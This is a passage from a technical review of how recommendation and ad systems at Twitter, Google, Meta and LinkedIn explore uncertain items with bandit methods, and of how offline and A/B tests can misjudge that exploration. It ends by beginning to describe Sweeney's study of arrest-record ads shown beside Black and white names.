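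Under Thompson sampling, the system predicts each ad's click rate with one random pass through the network and ranks the ads by those predictions. Twitter's live test used a UCB rule, under which the system made 100 predictions for each ad and took the fifth largest as its score. If an established ad's predictions all lie between 1.9% and 2.1%, while a new ad's predictions average 1.5% but vary so much that the fifth largest is 2.8%, the new ad ranks first.

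The researchers first compared the methods in a simulation built from a public data set in which 120 people had rated 300 ads. The table shows how much each method raised the click rate compared with choosing ads at random.

| Method | Gain over random ads |
|---|---|
| Greedy | 92% |
| Epsilon-greedy | 92% |
| Separate networks, different subsets, UCB | 139% |
| Separate networks, same data, UCB | 128% |
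| Heads, different subsets, UCB | 113% |
| Heads, same data, UCB | 96% |
| Dropout throughout, UCB | 97% |
| Hybrid, UCB | 82% |
| Hybrid, Thompson sampling | 68% |

Methods that needed less computation had smaller gains, and the hybrid that Twitter later deployed did worse than the greedy rule. Guo and colleagues suspected that networks with dropout need longer training. When they trained the hybrid beforehand for 500 passes over data from a greedy system, its gain rose to 129%. But the gain was 86% after 100 passes and 61% after 200, so it didn't rise steadily with training. The simulation showed seven ads to each of 120 people, 840 impressions in all, so chance could explain much of the variation.

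Each model received 2% of production traffic in a two-week live test. The hybrid served 2% more ads than the greedy system, but Guo and colleagues found no significant change in revenue and no direct improvement in product metrics. The hybrid did rank ads more accurately. On ads served at random, it ranked a clicked ad above an unclicked one 68.4% of the time, against 67.1% for the greedy model. The hybrid's design had scored slightly below the production model when both trained on the same data, so the researchers credit the improvement to the data that exploration collected.

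Users also tolerated this exploration much better than random exploration. In an earlier live test, epsilon-greedy had doubled the rate at which people dismissed ads or otherwise reacted negatively. With the hybrid, the rate fell by 2%. The two methods ran in separate experiments, possibly with different amounts of exploration, but the gap is large. Epsilon-greedy probably did worse because it also shows ads that the model predicts people will dislike.

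Scoring ads by an upper bound also overestimated their click rates, which had "undesired downstream consequences" elsewhere in the ad system. *LiRank* (Borisyuk, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), which describes LinkedIn's ranking models, explains that ad prices depend on predicted click rates. Twitter's engineers multiplied every score by the same constant, which lowers the scores without changing their order.

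Multiplying every score by a constant can correct the average prediction but leave the predictions for individual ads wrong. For example, two ads might both have a true click rate of 2%, but the long-running one has an upper bound of 2.2% and the new one has an upper bound of 4%. If they get equal traffic, multiplying by 0.645 brings the average score to 2%, but the predicted rate is 1.4% for the long-running ad and 2.6% for the new one. Guo and colleagues did not change the pricing, and they write that a system that explores needs more careful calibration.

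There is also a more basic objection to dropout. Jeon and colleagues point out that its spread does not shrink to zero however much data the network sees. A simple case shows why. Suppose the final score is the sum of contributions c₁ to c₂₅ from 25 units. With a dropout rate of one half, each contribution becomes either 0 or 2c, with equal probability, so

variance of the score = c₁² + c₂² + … + c₂₅².

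This formula doesn't include the number of impressions. If every unit contributes 0.04, the score is 1 and its standard deviation is 0.2 whether the ad has had ten impressions or ten million, unless training changes the contributions. An ad that has performed poorly over many impressions can therefore keep as large a bonus as a new ad. LinUCB's matrix, by contrast, grows with every impression.

### Google's neural linear bandit

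Google's method keeps a matrix of this kind. Su, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, describe its use on a short-video platform with billions of users. The platform first nominates hundreds of candidate videos for each request and then ranks them. The neural linear bandit changes the ranking by predicting whether the user will watch a video nearly to the end:

1. For user u and video a, take the 128 outputs of the network's last hidden layer as a vector φ. (In the live system the researchers added a few other features.)
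2. Over all training examples, add up the covariance matrix A = εI + Σ φφᵀ, with ε set to one millionth.
3. Compute the variance v = σ² φᵀA⁻¹φ, where σ² is a noise value that the engineers choose.
4. Draw a score at random from a normal distribution with variance v, centred on the network's ordinary score.
5. Convert the draws to probabilities and rank the videos by them.

This method uses LinUCB's matrix, but with learned features instead of hand-picked ones and a random draw instead of a fixed bonus. The scores in step 4 are log-odds, which are 0 when the completion probability is 50%, rise without limit as it approaches 100%, and fall without limit as it approaches 0%.

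Inverting a matrix after every impression would be too slow, so the system adds new examples to A throughout a training run but computes the inverse only once, at the end. Like any system that updates in batches, it can therefore keep exploring a new video after collecting enough data to judge it.

The design can also make the uncertainty too small. The network changes during training, but A keeps the vectors that earlier versions produced. If a later version encodes videos differently, the old vectors no longer describe the same kinds of videos, and a new video can look familiar when it isn't.

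Google also replaced the ordinary inverse with a pseudo-inverse, which remains stable when the data barely cover some combinations of features. An alternative, Cholesky decomposition, matched the network's own predictions more closely, but the pseudo-inverse was much faster. A pseudo-inverse ignores directions in which the matrix is zero. If the software's cut-off is high enough that it also treats very small values such as ε as zero, a video whose features point in a direction absent from the data gets a variance of zero, when its uncertainty should be largest.

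The random draws introduce an error in the opposite direction. Textbook Thompson sampling draws one set of last-layer weights and scores every video with it, so the scores of similar videos rise and fall together. Su and colleagues' published algorithm draws each video's score separately. Suppose an established video, whose score is known exactly, is 0.2 ahead of 500 almost identical new videos, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. A new video comes first about 2% of the time with one shared draw, but almost every time with separate draws, because only one of the 500 needs a high enough score. Each video's scores have the same spread in both cases, so checking videos one at a time would not reveal the difference.

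### How Google set the scale of uncertainty

The noise value σ² scales every variance in the system. Su and colleagues trained five versions of the ranking model and used the disagreement among their predictions as a compute-intensive proxy for the true uncertainty. They then set σ² to 10, which made the bandit's uncertainty "roughly in the same order" as the disagreement.

This check rules out gross errors, such as ranges a hundred times too wide, but it can miss smaller errors that matter, because two quantities of the same order can still differ by a factor of three. The reference is also imprecise. If predictions vary normally, the standard deviation of five of them can plausibly be anything from about a third to 1.7 times the true spread. Averaging over many videos reduces this error but doesn't show how accurate the estimate is for any particular video. Jeon and colleagues write that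 such sets of models, called ensembles, typically need around 100 members to work well.

Adding more models to the ensemble would not fill the gaps in its training data. If the platform has shown cooking videos only to people who already like cooking, all five models may predict that everyone else would skip them. Models trained on the same log can all make the same error, so similar predictions are not evidence that the predictions are correct.

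A single noise value also cannot suit every video. Suppose n impressions share a feature that no other impressions have, and users finish these videos with probability p. Statistical theory gives the estimated log-odds a standard deviation of about 1/√(n·p(1 − p)), while Google's formula gives √(10/n) regardless of p. The table compares the two after 1,000 impressions, assuming the network's average prediction is right.

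| True completion rate | Standard deviation in theory | Google's formula | Share of stated 90% ranges that contain the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.06 | 0.10 | 99% |
| 11% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 90% |
| 2% | 0.23 | 0.10 | 53% |

In this idealised case, the constant is right for videos that about one in nine viewers finish. The system is underconfident about videos that people often finish and overconfident about those they rarely finish, so it would explore the rarely finished videos too little.

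The match with the five models can also drift. For any data, the average of φᵀA⁻¹φ over the n examples in the matrix is almost exactly 128/n. The published algorithm carries A over from one training run to the next, so n keeps growing. When n has grown tenfold, the typical standard deviation is about a third of what it was, whether or not the real errors have shrunk. Engineers would need to repeat the comparison and reset σ² from time to time.

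In another test of reliability, Su and colleagues measured how the uncertainty varies with three features. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on the order of the values.

| Feature | Correlation with the bandit's uncertainty | Correlation with the five models' disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the video | −0.35 | −0.3 |
| Popularity of the video | −0.26 | −0.3 |
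| Activity of the user | 0.02 | about 0 |

The bandit's uncertainty is higher for new and unpopular videos, as it should be, and so is the ensemble's. Su and colleagues take the similarity as a sign that the estimates are reliable. It is reasonable evidence that exploration goes to the right kinds of videos. But multiplying every uncertainty by ten would leave the correlations unchanged, so they cannot show whether the ranges are too narrow or too wide. They also don't show that the two measures agree with each other. If two quantities have correlations of −0.35 and −0.3 with a video's age, the correlation between them could be anywhere from about −0.8 to nearly 1.

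The result for user activity is more troubling. The bandit's uncertainty is practically the same for a person with five past interactions as for one with 5,000, though one would expect it to be higher for the first. Perhaps completion depends mainly on the video. The network may instead give new users an average profile and treat it as well established, which would make the system overconfident about them. The ensemble can't show which explanation is right, because its members may all make the same mistake. Comparing predicted ranges with the completion rates of new users would test this directly, but Su and colleagues compare the uncertainty only with other models and with features.

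### What exploration achieved on Google's platform

The case for exploration is stronger at Google than at Twitter, whatever the faults of the uncertainty estimate. Su and colleagues first had to solve a problem with ordinary A/B tests, in which two groups of users get recommendations from different algorithms but share one catalogue. If exploration in the treatment group turns an unknown video into a hit, the control group's algorithm recommends it too, so the test doesn't measure that benefit.

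They therefore split users and content together. For example, 5% of users see only one 5% portion of the catalogue, and another 5% of users see only a different portion. All videos by one creator go in the same portion. The proportions matter because 5% of users could not generate enough impressions to change how the whole catalogue performs.

The researchers counted "discoverable" videos, meaning those that pass a given number of positive interactions. Interactions count only after a video has gathered enough of them to become ineligible for exploration, so a video can't pass merely because the exploration system kept showing it.

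The experiment with the largest gains used no uncertainty estimate. It reserved some positions for new or little-watched videos, chosen for their similarity to what the user had watched before. After a week, the number of videos with more than 100 positive interactions was 119.4% higher than in the control group. Over three months, there were 48.2% more videos with over 10,000 positive interactions and 53.8% more with over 10 million. The gap kept widening, which Su and colleagues attribute to creators in the treatment group making more videos that found an audience.

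They ran the neural linear bandit in a separate experiment with the same kind of split, and its gains were much smaller.

| | Reserved positions | Neural linear bandit |
|---|---|---|
| Uses an uncertainty estimate | no | yes |
| Videos with over 100 positive interactions in 7 days | +119.4% | +5.33% |
| Videos with over 1,000 positive interactions in 7 days | +58.5% | +5.66% |

The figure of 119.4% is evidence for giving new videos guaranteed exposure, not for the bandit. But the comparison doesn't show that reserving positions is the better method, because the bandit can only reorder videos that the nomination stage has already selected. Su and colleagues also did not match the two systems for the amount of exploration or how much it worsened users' experience.

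Making more videos discoverable helps creators directly. To find out whether it also helps users, Su and colleagues tested the effect of making fewer videos discoverable. For four weeks, they hid a random share of the catalogue from each user in the treatment group. The hidden videos stayed the same for each user but differed between users, so no video vanished for everyone. The system nominated extra candidates to replace those it filtered out. The number of satisfied daily users, as estimated by a model of survey answers, fell significantly. The loss grew over the four weeks and was roughly proportional to the reduction in discoverable videos.

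The researchers infer from this that a larger catalogue would raise satisfaction. They are applying a relationship observed when the catalogue shrinks to a case where it grows, and they acknowledge that the benefit may level off. Random removal also hides favourites along with obscure videos, while exploration adds mostly videos that the system had passed over. Losing favourites could hurt satisfaction much more than adding those videos helps.

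A long-term test at Pinterest, described in *PinEqualizer* (2026), addresses this objection. One group sees no fresh content, and the comparison group loses the same amount of content chosen at random, so any difference reflects the value of freshness and not the size of the catalogue. The short-term losses from exploration were smaller than the long-term gains in user retention. *PinEqualizer* also considers Google's split of users and content, but finds it unsuitable for measuring effects on users because each participant sees only a fraction of the catalogue. Google avoids some of this difficulty by running separate tests for creators and users.

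A separate six-week trial tested the bandit on users, with 0.3% of traffic in each group and the full catalogue available to both. Positive interactions rose by 1.49% for videos less than an hour old (95% confidence interval 1.20% to 1.77%) and by 2.55% for videos up to three days old. Users responded positively to 1.25% more topics, and the number of satisfied daily users rose steadily. This is better than Twitter's result, where exploration caused little or no loss but brought no direct gain.

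In both companies' trials, however, the control system did not deliberately explore. The trials show that adding this kind of exploration helped, or at least did no harm, but not how much the uncertainty estimate contributed. Neither trial included a group that received random noise of the same average size regardless of the model's uncertainty, or a group that received the same bandit with wider or narrower uncertainty ranges.

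Su and colleagues also tested whether exploration improves the model, as Guo and colleagues had done. Normally the models in both groups of an A/B test train on one shared pool of data. Here each model trained only on its own group's data, and the researchers then used both models in the same greedy system. User satisfaction was higher with the model trained on exploratory data, and the gap kept growing over three months. That model's five heads also disagreed less with one another, but this finding is less informative because disagreement among five such heads had determined what to explore. The exploration came from an ensemble, so the result supports exploration by uncertainty in general more than the neural linear bandit in particular.

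### Meta's epistemic neural recommendation

An ensemble of 100 networks is too expensive for a large platform. Researchers at Meta instead adopted the epinet, a small network that attaches to a large one and imitates an ensemble. In the version that Zhu calls epistemic neural recommendation, the system first condenses the features of the user and the item into vectors and multiplies them element by element to capture how the two interact. It joins these three vectors into one, x, and computes

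score = f(x) + [g(x, z) + h(x, z)]ᵀz.

Here f gives the ordinary prediction and z is a short list of random numbers, five in Zhu's experiments. The networks g and h turn z into a change in the score. The weights of h are random and fixed, while training adjusts g so that the total score fits the observed rewards for many values of z. The network g learns to cancel the random variation from h where data are plentiful, but the variation remains where data are scarce and acts as the uncertainty. For Thompson sampling, the system draws one z, computes every item's score with it, and shows the highest-scoring item. Because all items share the same z, the scores of similar items move together, which avoids the problem of the 500 separate draws.

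Zhu reports gains of at least 9% in click rate and 6% in user ratings over the best earlier methods, measured on public data sets rather than live traffic. On Microsoft news data, the method reached a click rate of 22.8%, compared with 20.9% for the best ensemble. Part of that gain came from a better way of combining features. With a common recommendation network as the base, greedy selection reached 18.1%, an ensemble 20.9% and an epinet 21.9%. On the other data set, KuaiRec, the 6% gain was for users not seen in training. During learning, the average rating was 2.62, compared with 2.55 for the best ensemble.

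The method also needed fewer interactions. It reached a 20% click rate on the news data after 62,000 interactions, while the best earlier method needed 142,000. On KuaiRec it needed 29% fewer. The ensemble took about five times as long to train. Methods like Google's, which compute uncertainty from the last layer, took several times as long per decision in Zhu's implementation, although Google reduces this time by updating its inverse only once per run.

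Jeon and colleagues tested the epinet on live Facebook Reels traffic, using it to propose videos with fewer than 10,000 impressions. Data on these videos are sparse because only about 1% of recommendations lead to a like. The test ran for five days with around 12 million users in each group. Impressions of these new videos rose by 17% overall, mostly among those with the fewest impressions. Likes per impression also rose most for those videos, and users completed more of the videos they saw.

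Some of the extra likes may come from more accurate predictions rather than better uncertainty estimates, because the control system lacked both the epinet and the additional prediction network that works alongside it. Five days is also too short to show whether the additional exposure helped these videos find a lasting audience.

### Production systems since 2024

Google has since used uncertainty more cautiously on short videos. *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that withholds a new video from users who are a poor match for it. The system keeps a Beta posterior for each video's satisfaction rate, with mean μ and standard deviation s, and removes the video from a user's list if the ranking model's prediction for that user is below μ − 2s.

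The filter becomes stricter as data accumulate. With a uniform prior, a video's threshold is about 7% after it has satisfied 3 of its first 10 viewers and 21% after it has satisfied 30 of its first 100. A standard deviation that is too small would make the filter strict too early and keep the video from viewers who might have liked it.

In a live test that again split users and content, the filter cut exploratory impressions by 20%, while the number of videos the main system could recommend grew by 10%. Users were also more satisfied with the new videos they saw. Wang and colleagues compared their predictions with observed satisfaction and found good agreement except at very low rates, where they judged the errors harmless. This check covers the predicted rates for users but not the Beta ranges, so it does not show whether two standard deviations is the right margin.

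LinkedIn uses a method similar to Google's neural linear bandit. Borisyuk and colleagues report using Bayesian linear regression on the last layer of a ranking network to draw samples for Thompson sampling. The same system has a layer that corrects predicted click rates during training, but it doesn't correct their uncertainty.

A newer LinkedIn system, described in *From Prediction to Incrementality* (Wei, Bencina and colleagues, 2026), chooses which members should see marketing messages. It estimates how much a message would change a member's behaviour, and draws the estimates at random to explore. It derives the uncertainty from the last layer by Laplace approximation, which measures how sharply the fit to the data worsens as the weights move away from their best values. For yes-or-no outcomes, this method weights each example by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. This addresses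 the main weakness of Google's constant noise value, but the method still treats everything below the last layer as certain.

In a simulation whose starting data covered some actions very poorly, the exploring version earned less than the greedy one at first, then overtook it after about 50 updates. In an eight-week live test, the new system raised LinkedIn's measure of long-term value by 7.2% (95% confidence interval 0.3% to 14.1%). The 7.2% gain is for the whole system, including the new way of estimating effects, a method for allocating messages under budget limits, and a rule against sending messages expected to do harm. Wei and colleagues did not test exploration separately on live traffic.

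## Offline tests that fail to reveal bad exploration

Live experiments like those at Twitter, Google and LinkedIn take engineering time and expose users to an unproven system, so developers usually test a new bandit first on old logs, which record what an earlier system showed and how people responded. These logs contain no responses to items the earlier system did not show. Offline tests handle this gap in different ways, and some common tests count the losses from exploration but not its benefit.

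### Replay evaluation

The Yahoo results for LinUCB came from a method called replay. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, analyse it in detail. It has four steps:

1. Take the next event in the log, which consists of a reader, the article that the old system showed, and a click or no click.
2. Run the new algorithm to find which article it would have chosen for this reader.
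3. If the two choices agree, keep the event. Count its reward and let the new algorithm learn from it.
4. If they differ, discard the event and leave the new algorithm unchanged.

The average reward over the kept events is the new algorithm's estimated click rate. If the old system picked each of K articles with equal probability, every event has the same chance, 1/K, of being kept. Li and colleagues prove that the kept events then follow the same distribution as a live run. The proof covers algorithms that learn as they go, so a bandit that explores well benefits from that exploration later in the replay.

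This accuracy requires a lot of data. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* notes that, with K articles to choose from, keeping T events takes KT logged events on average. Yahoo collected about 40 million events with randomly chosen articles over ten days in November 2009. About 20 articles were available at a time, which leaves roughly 2 million events for a replay. With a catalogue of 10,000 items, the same number of logged events would leave about 4,000.

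Li and colleagues found that replay closely matched live traffic when estimating the click rates of single articles and of a fixed policy. For algorithms that learn, unlogged business rules, such as forcing an article onto the page at certain hours, distorted the live figures, so they divided each model's replayed click rate by its live one and compared the ratios day by day. The ratios for two simple models rose and fell together with a slope of 1.019. In a comparison involving a more personalised model, the slope was 1.113. They conclude that replay compares models reliably, but if the fitted line passes near the origin, a slope of 1.113 means that replay misjudged one model relative to the other by about 11%, almost as much as LinUCB's 12.5% gain over epsilon-greedy without features.

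A single replay can also miss an algorithm that sometimes fails badly. Li and colleagues give an extreme example with one article that everybody clicks and one that nobody clicks. The algorithm permanently chooses one based on a random feature of the first reader. Its expected click rate is 50%, but any one replay gives either 100% or 0%. A bandit that drops good items after a few unlucky impressions has a milder form of this fault, and a developer can detect it only by repeating the replay many times.

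Most logs are not random, which can make replay estimates badly wrong. Suppose cooking fans make up 20% of users and finish a certain cooking video 10% of the time, while everyone else finishes it 1% of the time. The old system showed the video only to fans. If a new system would show it to everyone, replay keeps only the fans' events and estimates a completion rate of 10%, but the true rate across all users is 2.8%.

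### Weighting by the probability of being shown

Inverse propensity weighting can use logs in which some items were likelier to appear than others. The propensity p is the probability with which the old system chose the item it showed. To estimate the click rate if everyone saw a particular ad, the method adds up r/p over the events that showed the ad, where r is the reward, and divides by the total number of events n:

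estimated click rate = (1/n) Σ r/p.

An impression with a propensity of 2% gets a weight of 50, because it stands for 50 similar occasions on which the system usually showed something else.

Suppose a log has 100,000 events, and the system showed a new ad with a probability of 2%. The ad received 2,000 impressions and 60 clicks, so its click rate is 3%. Weighting each click by 50, the inverse of the probability, gives an estimate of 60 × 50 / 100,000, which is also 3%. If the system wrongly logs the probability as 1%, each click gets a weight of 100, and the estimate doubles to 6%.

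The mistake is easy to find here. The weights should add up to about 100,000 but come to 200,000, and dividing by that sum instead of n restores the 3%. An error that affects only some events is harder to remove. Suppose half the events were in the evening, when the ad's click rate was 4%, and half in the daytime, when it was 2%. If the log has the wrong probability only for the evening, the estimate is 5%, and dividing by the sum of the weights still gives 3.3% instead of 3%.

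Whether a platform knows its propensities depends on how it explores. Shen, Cai and Song (2021) point out in *Doubly Robust Interval Estimation for Optimal Policy Evaluation in Online Learning* that engineers set the exploration probability under epsilon-greedy, but that it is only implicit in UCB and Thompson sampling. A platform that uses Thompson sampling can estimate its probability of choosing each item by repeating the random draws. For an item with a true probability of 1%, however, 1,000 repetitions leave a typical relative error of about 30%, and reducing that to 10% takes about 10,000. A UCB rule always picks the item with the highest score, so every other item has a probability of zero and no weight can make up for its absence from the logs.

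### Calibrating estimated propensities

When nobody recorded the propensities, analysts must estimate them with a model. In *Uncertainty Calibration for Counterfactual Propensity Estimation in Recommendation*, Hu, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested whether calibrating such estimates improves recommendations. In their setting, the propensity is the probability that the log contains a user's response to an item, meaning a click or rating. If p is the true propensity and q the estimate, the weighting distorts an event's contribution by (q − p)/q. For a true 2% estimated as 1%, this is −1, an error as large as the contribution itself.

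The experiments used three data sets that include responses to randomly chosen items, which allow a fair final test. Coat has ratings by 290 users of 300 coats. Yahoo! R3 has about 300,000 music ratings, of which 54,000 are for randomly chosen songs. KuaiRand has about 2.6 million interactions with short videos, nearly half of them with randomly chosen videos. The table shows the effect of Platt scaling. The ranking score averages six measures of how well the final recommendations matched users' tastes.

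| | Coat | Yahoo! R3 | KuaiRand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error before | 0.146 | 0.113 | – |
| Calibration error after | 0.043 | 0.030 | – |
| Ranking score, no weights | 1.202 | 0.876 | – |
| Ranking score, raw weights | 1.208 | 0.879 | 0.840 |
| Ranking score, calibrated weights | 1.230 | 0.892 | 0.872 |

Raw weights were barely better than no weights, and calibration added 1.5% to 3.8%. Dropout and ensembles, which Twitter used to estimate uncertainty, hardly reduced the calibration error.

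Calibrated propensities do not guarantee an unbiased weighted estimate, although Hu and colleagues write that they do. In the Coat dataset, users' own choices cover 6,960 of 87,000 possible user-coat pairs, or 8%. A model that gives every pair a propensity of 8% is perfectly calibrated, yet it weights every event equally and so corrects nothing. Their calibration error also treats gaps of the same size alike, even when they affect the weights differently. An underestimate of one percentage point doubles the weight if the propensity should be 2%, but raises it by only 2% if the propensity should be 51%.

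### A greedy model that wins offline

*Exploitation Over Exploration* (Pires, Azevedo and colleagues, 2025) compared four linear bandits on standard recommendation data. One was purely greedy, and the other three added epsilon-greedy exploration, LinUCB's bonus or Thompson sampling to the same linear model. The data came from Amazon (beauty products, books and games), BestBuy, two versions of the Delicious bookmarking data, two MovieLens film-rating data sets, and the shopping data set RetailRocket.

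The researchers sorted each data set by time. They used the first half to learn numerical descriptions of the items and to tune the algorithms. They divided the second half into ten batches. In each batch, the algorithms recommended 20 items per user and then updated their models. The score, NDCG@20, is higher when the items the user went on to choose appear near the top of the list.

The greedy model came first on five of the nine data sets and first or second on eight. The abstract gives the latter as "over 90%", but it is 89%. In each of its five wins, the greedy model beat the best explorer by less than 1%. The largest gap was on the smaller MovieLens collection, where all three explorers beat the greedy model, the best of them by 3%. Only the greedy model's advantage over epsilon-greedy was statistically significant across the data sets.

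Tuning also favoured little exploration. On all nine data sets, it selected the lowest available setting for both LinUCB (a bonus multiplier α of 0.1) and epsilon-greedy (1% random choices). Thompson sampling was given more than the minimum exploration on five data sets, and usually scored poorly on those. The small margins are unsurprising because the study mostly compared a greedy model with nearly greedy ones.

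A low α does not necessarily mean the test is faulty, because LinUCB computes its bonus as if rewards had a standard deviation of 1. A response with a 2% probability has a standard deviation of only 0.14, so an α of 0.1 amounts to about 0.7 correctly scaled standard deviations. But if tuning always selects the lowest α offered, that suggests it would have selected a lower one if available.

### Is the test at fault, or exploration?

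Pires and colleagues blame the evaluation. The log fixes the rewards in advance, so recommending an item the user never came across counts as a mistake, even if the user would have loved it. The protocol also removed much of the need to explore by excluding test interactions with items missing from the first half of the data. This left out the cold start of new items, where exploration should help most.

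They add that algorithms that explore well should pull ahead as they gather more varied information, whereas the four algorithms' scores stayed almost parallel. That fits their explanation, but the same pattern would appear if exploration had no value on these data.

Pires and colleagues then tried methods designed to correct for the old system's choices, and the greedy model won again. It scored 0.0164 against 0.0151 for the best explorer under inverse propensity weighting, and 0.0162 against 0.0150 under the doubly robust method, which combines weighting with a model's predictions. They take this as a sign that even these methods favour exploitation. This reasoning is weak on its own, because it treats a greedy win as evidence of a biased test whether or not the test includes a correction.

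A better reason to distrust the corrected results is that existing methods of this kind assume the evaluated policy is static, meaning that its choices do not depend on what it has learned during the test (Praharaj, Chang and colleagues, 2026, *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference*). A static evaluation counts the clicks that an exploratory choice loses immediately, but not the benefit of the better choices it makes possible later.

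Suppose an established ad has a click rate of 2%. A new ad has a 20% chance of having a 3% rate and an 80% chance of having a 1% rate, so its expected rate is 1.4%. Showing it for 1,000 impressions in place of the established ad loses 6 clicks on average. Those impressions are almost always enough to tell which rate it has, since a 3% ad gets about 30 clicks and a 1% ad about 10. If 99,000 impressions remain, switching to a 3% ad gains 990 clicks, so the 20% chance of finding one gives an expected gain of 198. After subtracting the 6 clicks lost in the trial, the expected net gain is 192, but a static evaluation records only the loss.

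Some offline tests avoid this flaw. In Yahoo's replay of logs of random recommendations, the algorithms learned as they went, and LinUCB beat epsilon-greedy. But the comparison did not include a purely greedy model, so it shows the benefit of directing exploration well without showing whether exploring is better than not exploring.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than the study's title implies. These common protocols cannot show whether exploration helps, so a greedy algorithm's win under them is no reason to remove exploration from a live system. The results also don't show that exploration would have helped on these data, and Zhou, Li and Wang found that a well-tuned greedy rule can match Thompson sampling over a short period. A more decisive test would run the same four algorithms on logs of randomly chosen actions or in a simulator that responds to their choices.

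Praharaj and colleagues propose a simulation of this kind. They estimate each option's reward distribution from the log, run the complete learning algorithm many times on simulated rewards, and widen the resulting confidence interval to allow for errors in the estimates. In their experiments, these intervals contained the true average reward about as often as they should, while intervals from standard methods often missed it. One experiment used data from a trial of payments for phone surveys in Uganda. The method needs a log with enough exploration, and they developed it for a fixed set of options without user features, which is much simpler than a recommender's catalogue.

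### Why an A/B test can mislead too

A live test can also understate the benefit of exploration. *Evaluating Online Bandit Exploration In Large-Scale Recommender System* (Guo, Naeff and colleagues, 2023) describes adding a UCB bonus to short-video recommendations at Meta, based on how often each user had seen each topic. When both groups share one model, as in an ordinary A/B test, the test group watches some less suitable videos so that the system can learn, and the control group benefits from what the system learns without having to watch such videos.

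For the first three weeks of the test, both groups shared a model as usual. For the next two weeks, each group had its own model, trained daily on its own data. Plays in the test group rose at first, fell partway back, and rose again after the models were separated. The overall increase was around 0.5%.

One would expect this pattern if a shared model spreads the benefits. But the phases ran one after the other, and the researchers suggest that novelty may explain part of the early rise. Running shared and separate models at the same time would rule out changes over time as an explanation.

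Guo, Naeff and colleagues treat the two phases as lower and upper bounds on the benefit. The upper bound is doubtful because, after a full launch, the model would learn from exploration by all users, which could make the benefit larger than in the second phase. The model would also have more ordinary data, which could make exploration less valuable. Even with separate models, the user groups still share a catalogue, a problem that Google's experiment avoided by splitting videos as well as users.

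### Why simple averages come out too low

Logs from a bandit can mislead even an analyst who only wants to know an item's click rate. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove that many common bandits, including greedy and UCB rules, produce averages that are too low in expectation. One of their examples has only three rounds. The system shows items A and B once each, then shows the one with the better result again, choosing A in a tie. If both have a true click rate of 50%, there are four equally likely starts:

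| First result for A | First result for B | Item shown third | Expected final average for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| click | click | A | 75% |
| click | no click | A | 75% |
| no click | click | B | 0% |
| no click | no click | A | 25% |

The mean of the last column is 43.75%, so the averages for A and B are each 6.25 percentage points too low. This happens because later impressions correct a lucky start but often not an unlucky one, the same asymmetry that drives the feedback loop.

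The size of the error depends on how much the system explores. *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (Wang, Chen and Lu, 2026) derives it for UCB rules over long horizons. For two equally good items with 50% click rates, the formula for UCB1 gives an average that is about 0.07 standard errors too low after 1,000 rounds and 0.05 too low after a million. The error is this small because it is inversely proportional to the exploration bonus, which is very large in UCB1. Scaling the bonus down to a tenth would make the error about ten times as large, if the approximation still holds. The paper describes this as a trade-off in which more exploration reduces bias but increases regret. Tuning that favours minimal exploration, as in the study by Pires and colleagues, therefore also makes the resulting logs less reliable.

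Inverse propensity weighting removes the bias, but its estimates can vary greatly when an item becomes unlikely to appear. To reduce this variation, Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, assign each round a predicted reward m based on earlier data. If the system showed the item, they correct this value to m + (r − m)/p, where r is the observed reward and p is the probability that the system would show the item. They then give less weight to rounds in which the item was unlikely to appear.

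The method of Hadad and colleagues requires the log to contain the correct probability of showing the item in every round, and that probability must never be zero. The item must also keep receiving impressions as the experiment goes on. If a bandit shows an item 20 times and then drops it permanently, no reweighting can recover its click rate. Hadad and colleagues also assume that people's responses do not change over time, which is unlikely for news.

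UCB logs do not meet these conditions, because UCB does not choose items randomly. Wang, Chen and Lu suggest subtracting the error that their formula predicts, which works only if the number of times UCB shows each item settles into a predictable pattern. That may not happen if the model is wrong. *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (2025) finds that LinUCB's policy may never converge when its assumptions fail, which can invalidate later statistical tests. Thompson sampling is randomized, but *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference* (2026) notes that ordinary confidence intervals can still fail, especially when several items are equally good.

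### What a platform would need to record

To check whether its uncertainty was right, a platform would need to save the following for each impression, as they stood at the moment of the decision:

- the items that were eligible, the user information that the model received, and the version of the model;
- the predicted reward and the stated uncertainty for every eligible item, or at least for a random sample of them;
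- the probability of showing the chosen item, or the settings needed to recompute it;
- any business rule that overrode the algorithm;
- the response, including delayed ones such as purchases and complaints.

Meta's test included a measure that uses some of this information. Guo, Naeff and colleagues calculated the probability that each of about 30 topics was a user's favourite and compared these probabilities with the topics the system recommended. A small difference shows that the system explored in line with its stated beliefs, but not that those beliefs were correct, so an overconfident system could score well.

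A platform needs some random impressions to check whether its uncertainty ranges for click rates are right. Suppose it has 1,000 new ads and states that each has a click rate very close to 2%. It shows each ad to 100 randomly chosen users. If the stated rates are right, about 134 ads should get no clicks, give or take 11. If about 330 get none, while the average click rate is still 2%, the true rates vary far more than the platform stated, and its ranges are too narrow. The test uses 100,000 impressions and has to include the ads that the bandit has stopped showing. To learn whether the ranges are also right for a smaller group of users, the platform would have to repeat the test within that group.

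## Google search ads shown beside Black and white names

Outside researchers rarely see a platform's decision logs. They have studied Google's search ads by running searches as ordinary users do, and by buying ads and reading the statistics that Google gives its advertisers.

### Sweeney's study of arrest ads

In the autumn of 2012, Sweeney searched for 2,184 full names on google.com and on the news site Reuters, which also carried Google's ads (*Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, 2013). The first names were ones that US parents had given mostly to Black babies, such as DeShawn and Latoya, or mostly to white babies, such as Geoffrey and Jill. The most frequent advertiser was Instant Checkmate, a company that sells public records. Some of its ads were neutral, while others suggested that the person had an arrest or criminal record. The table shows how many of its ads suggested such a record.

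| Site | Beside Black names | Beside white names |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters | 291 of 488 (60%) | 308 of 638 (48%) |
| Google | 335 of 366 (92%) | 53 of 66 (80%) |

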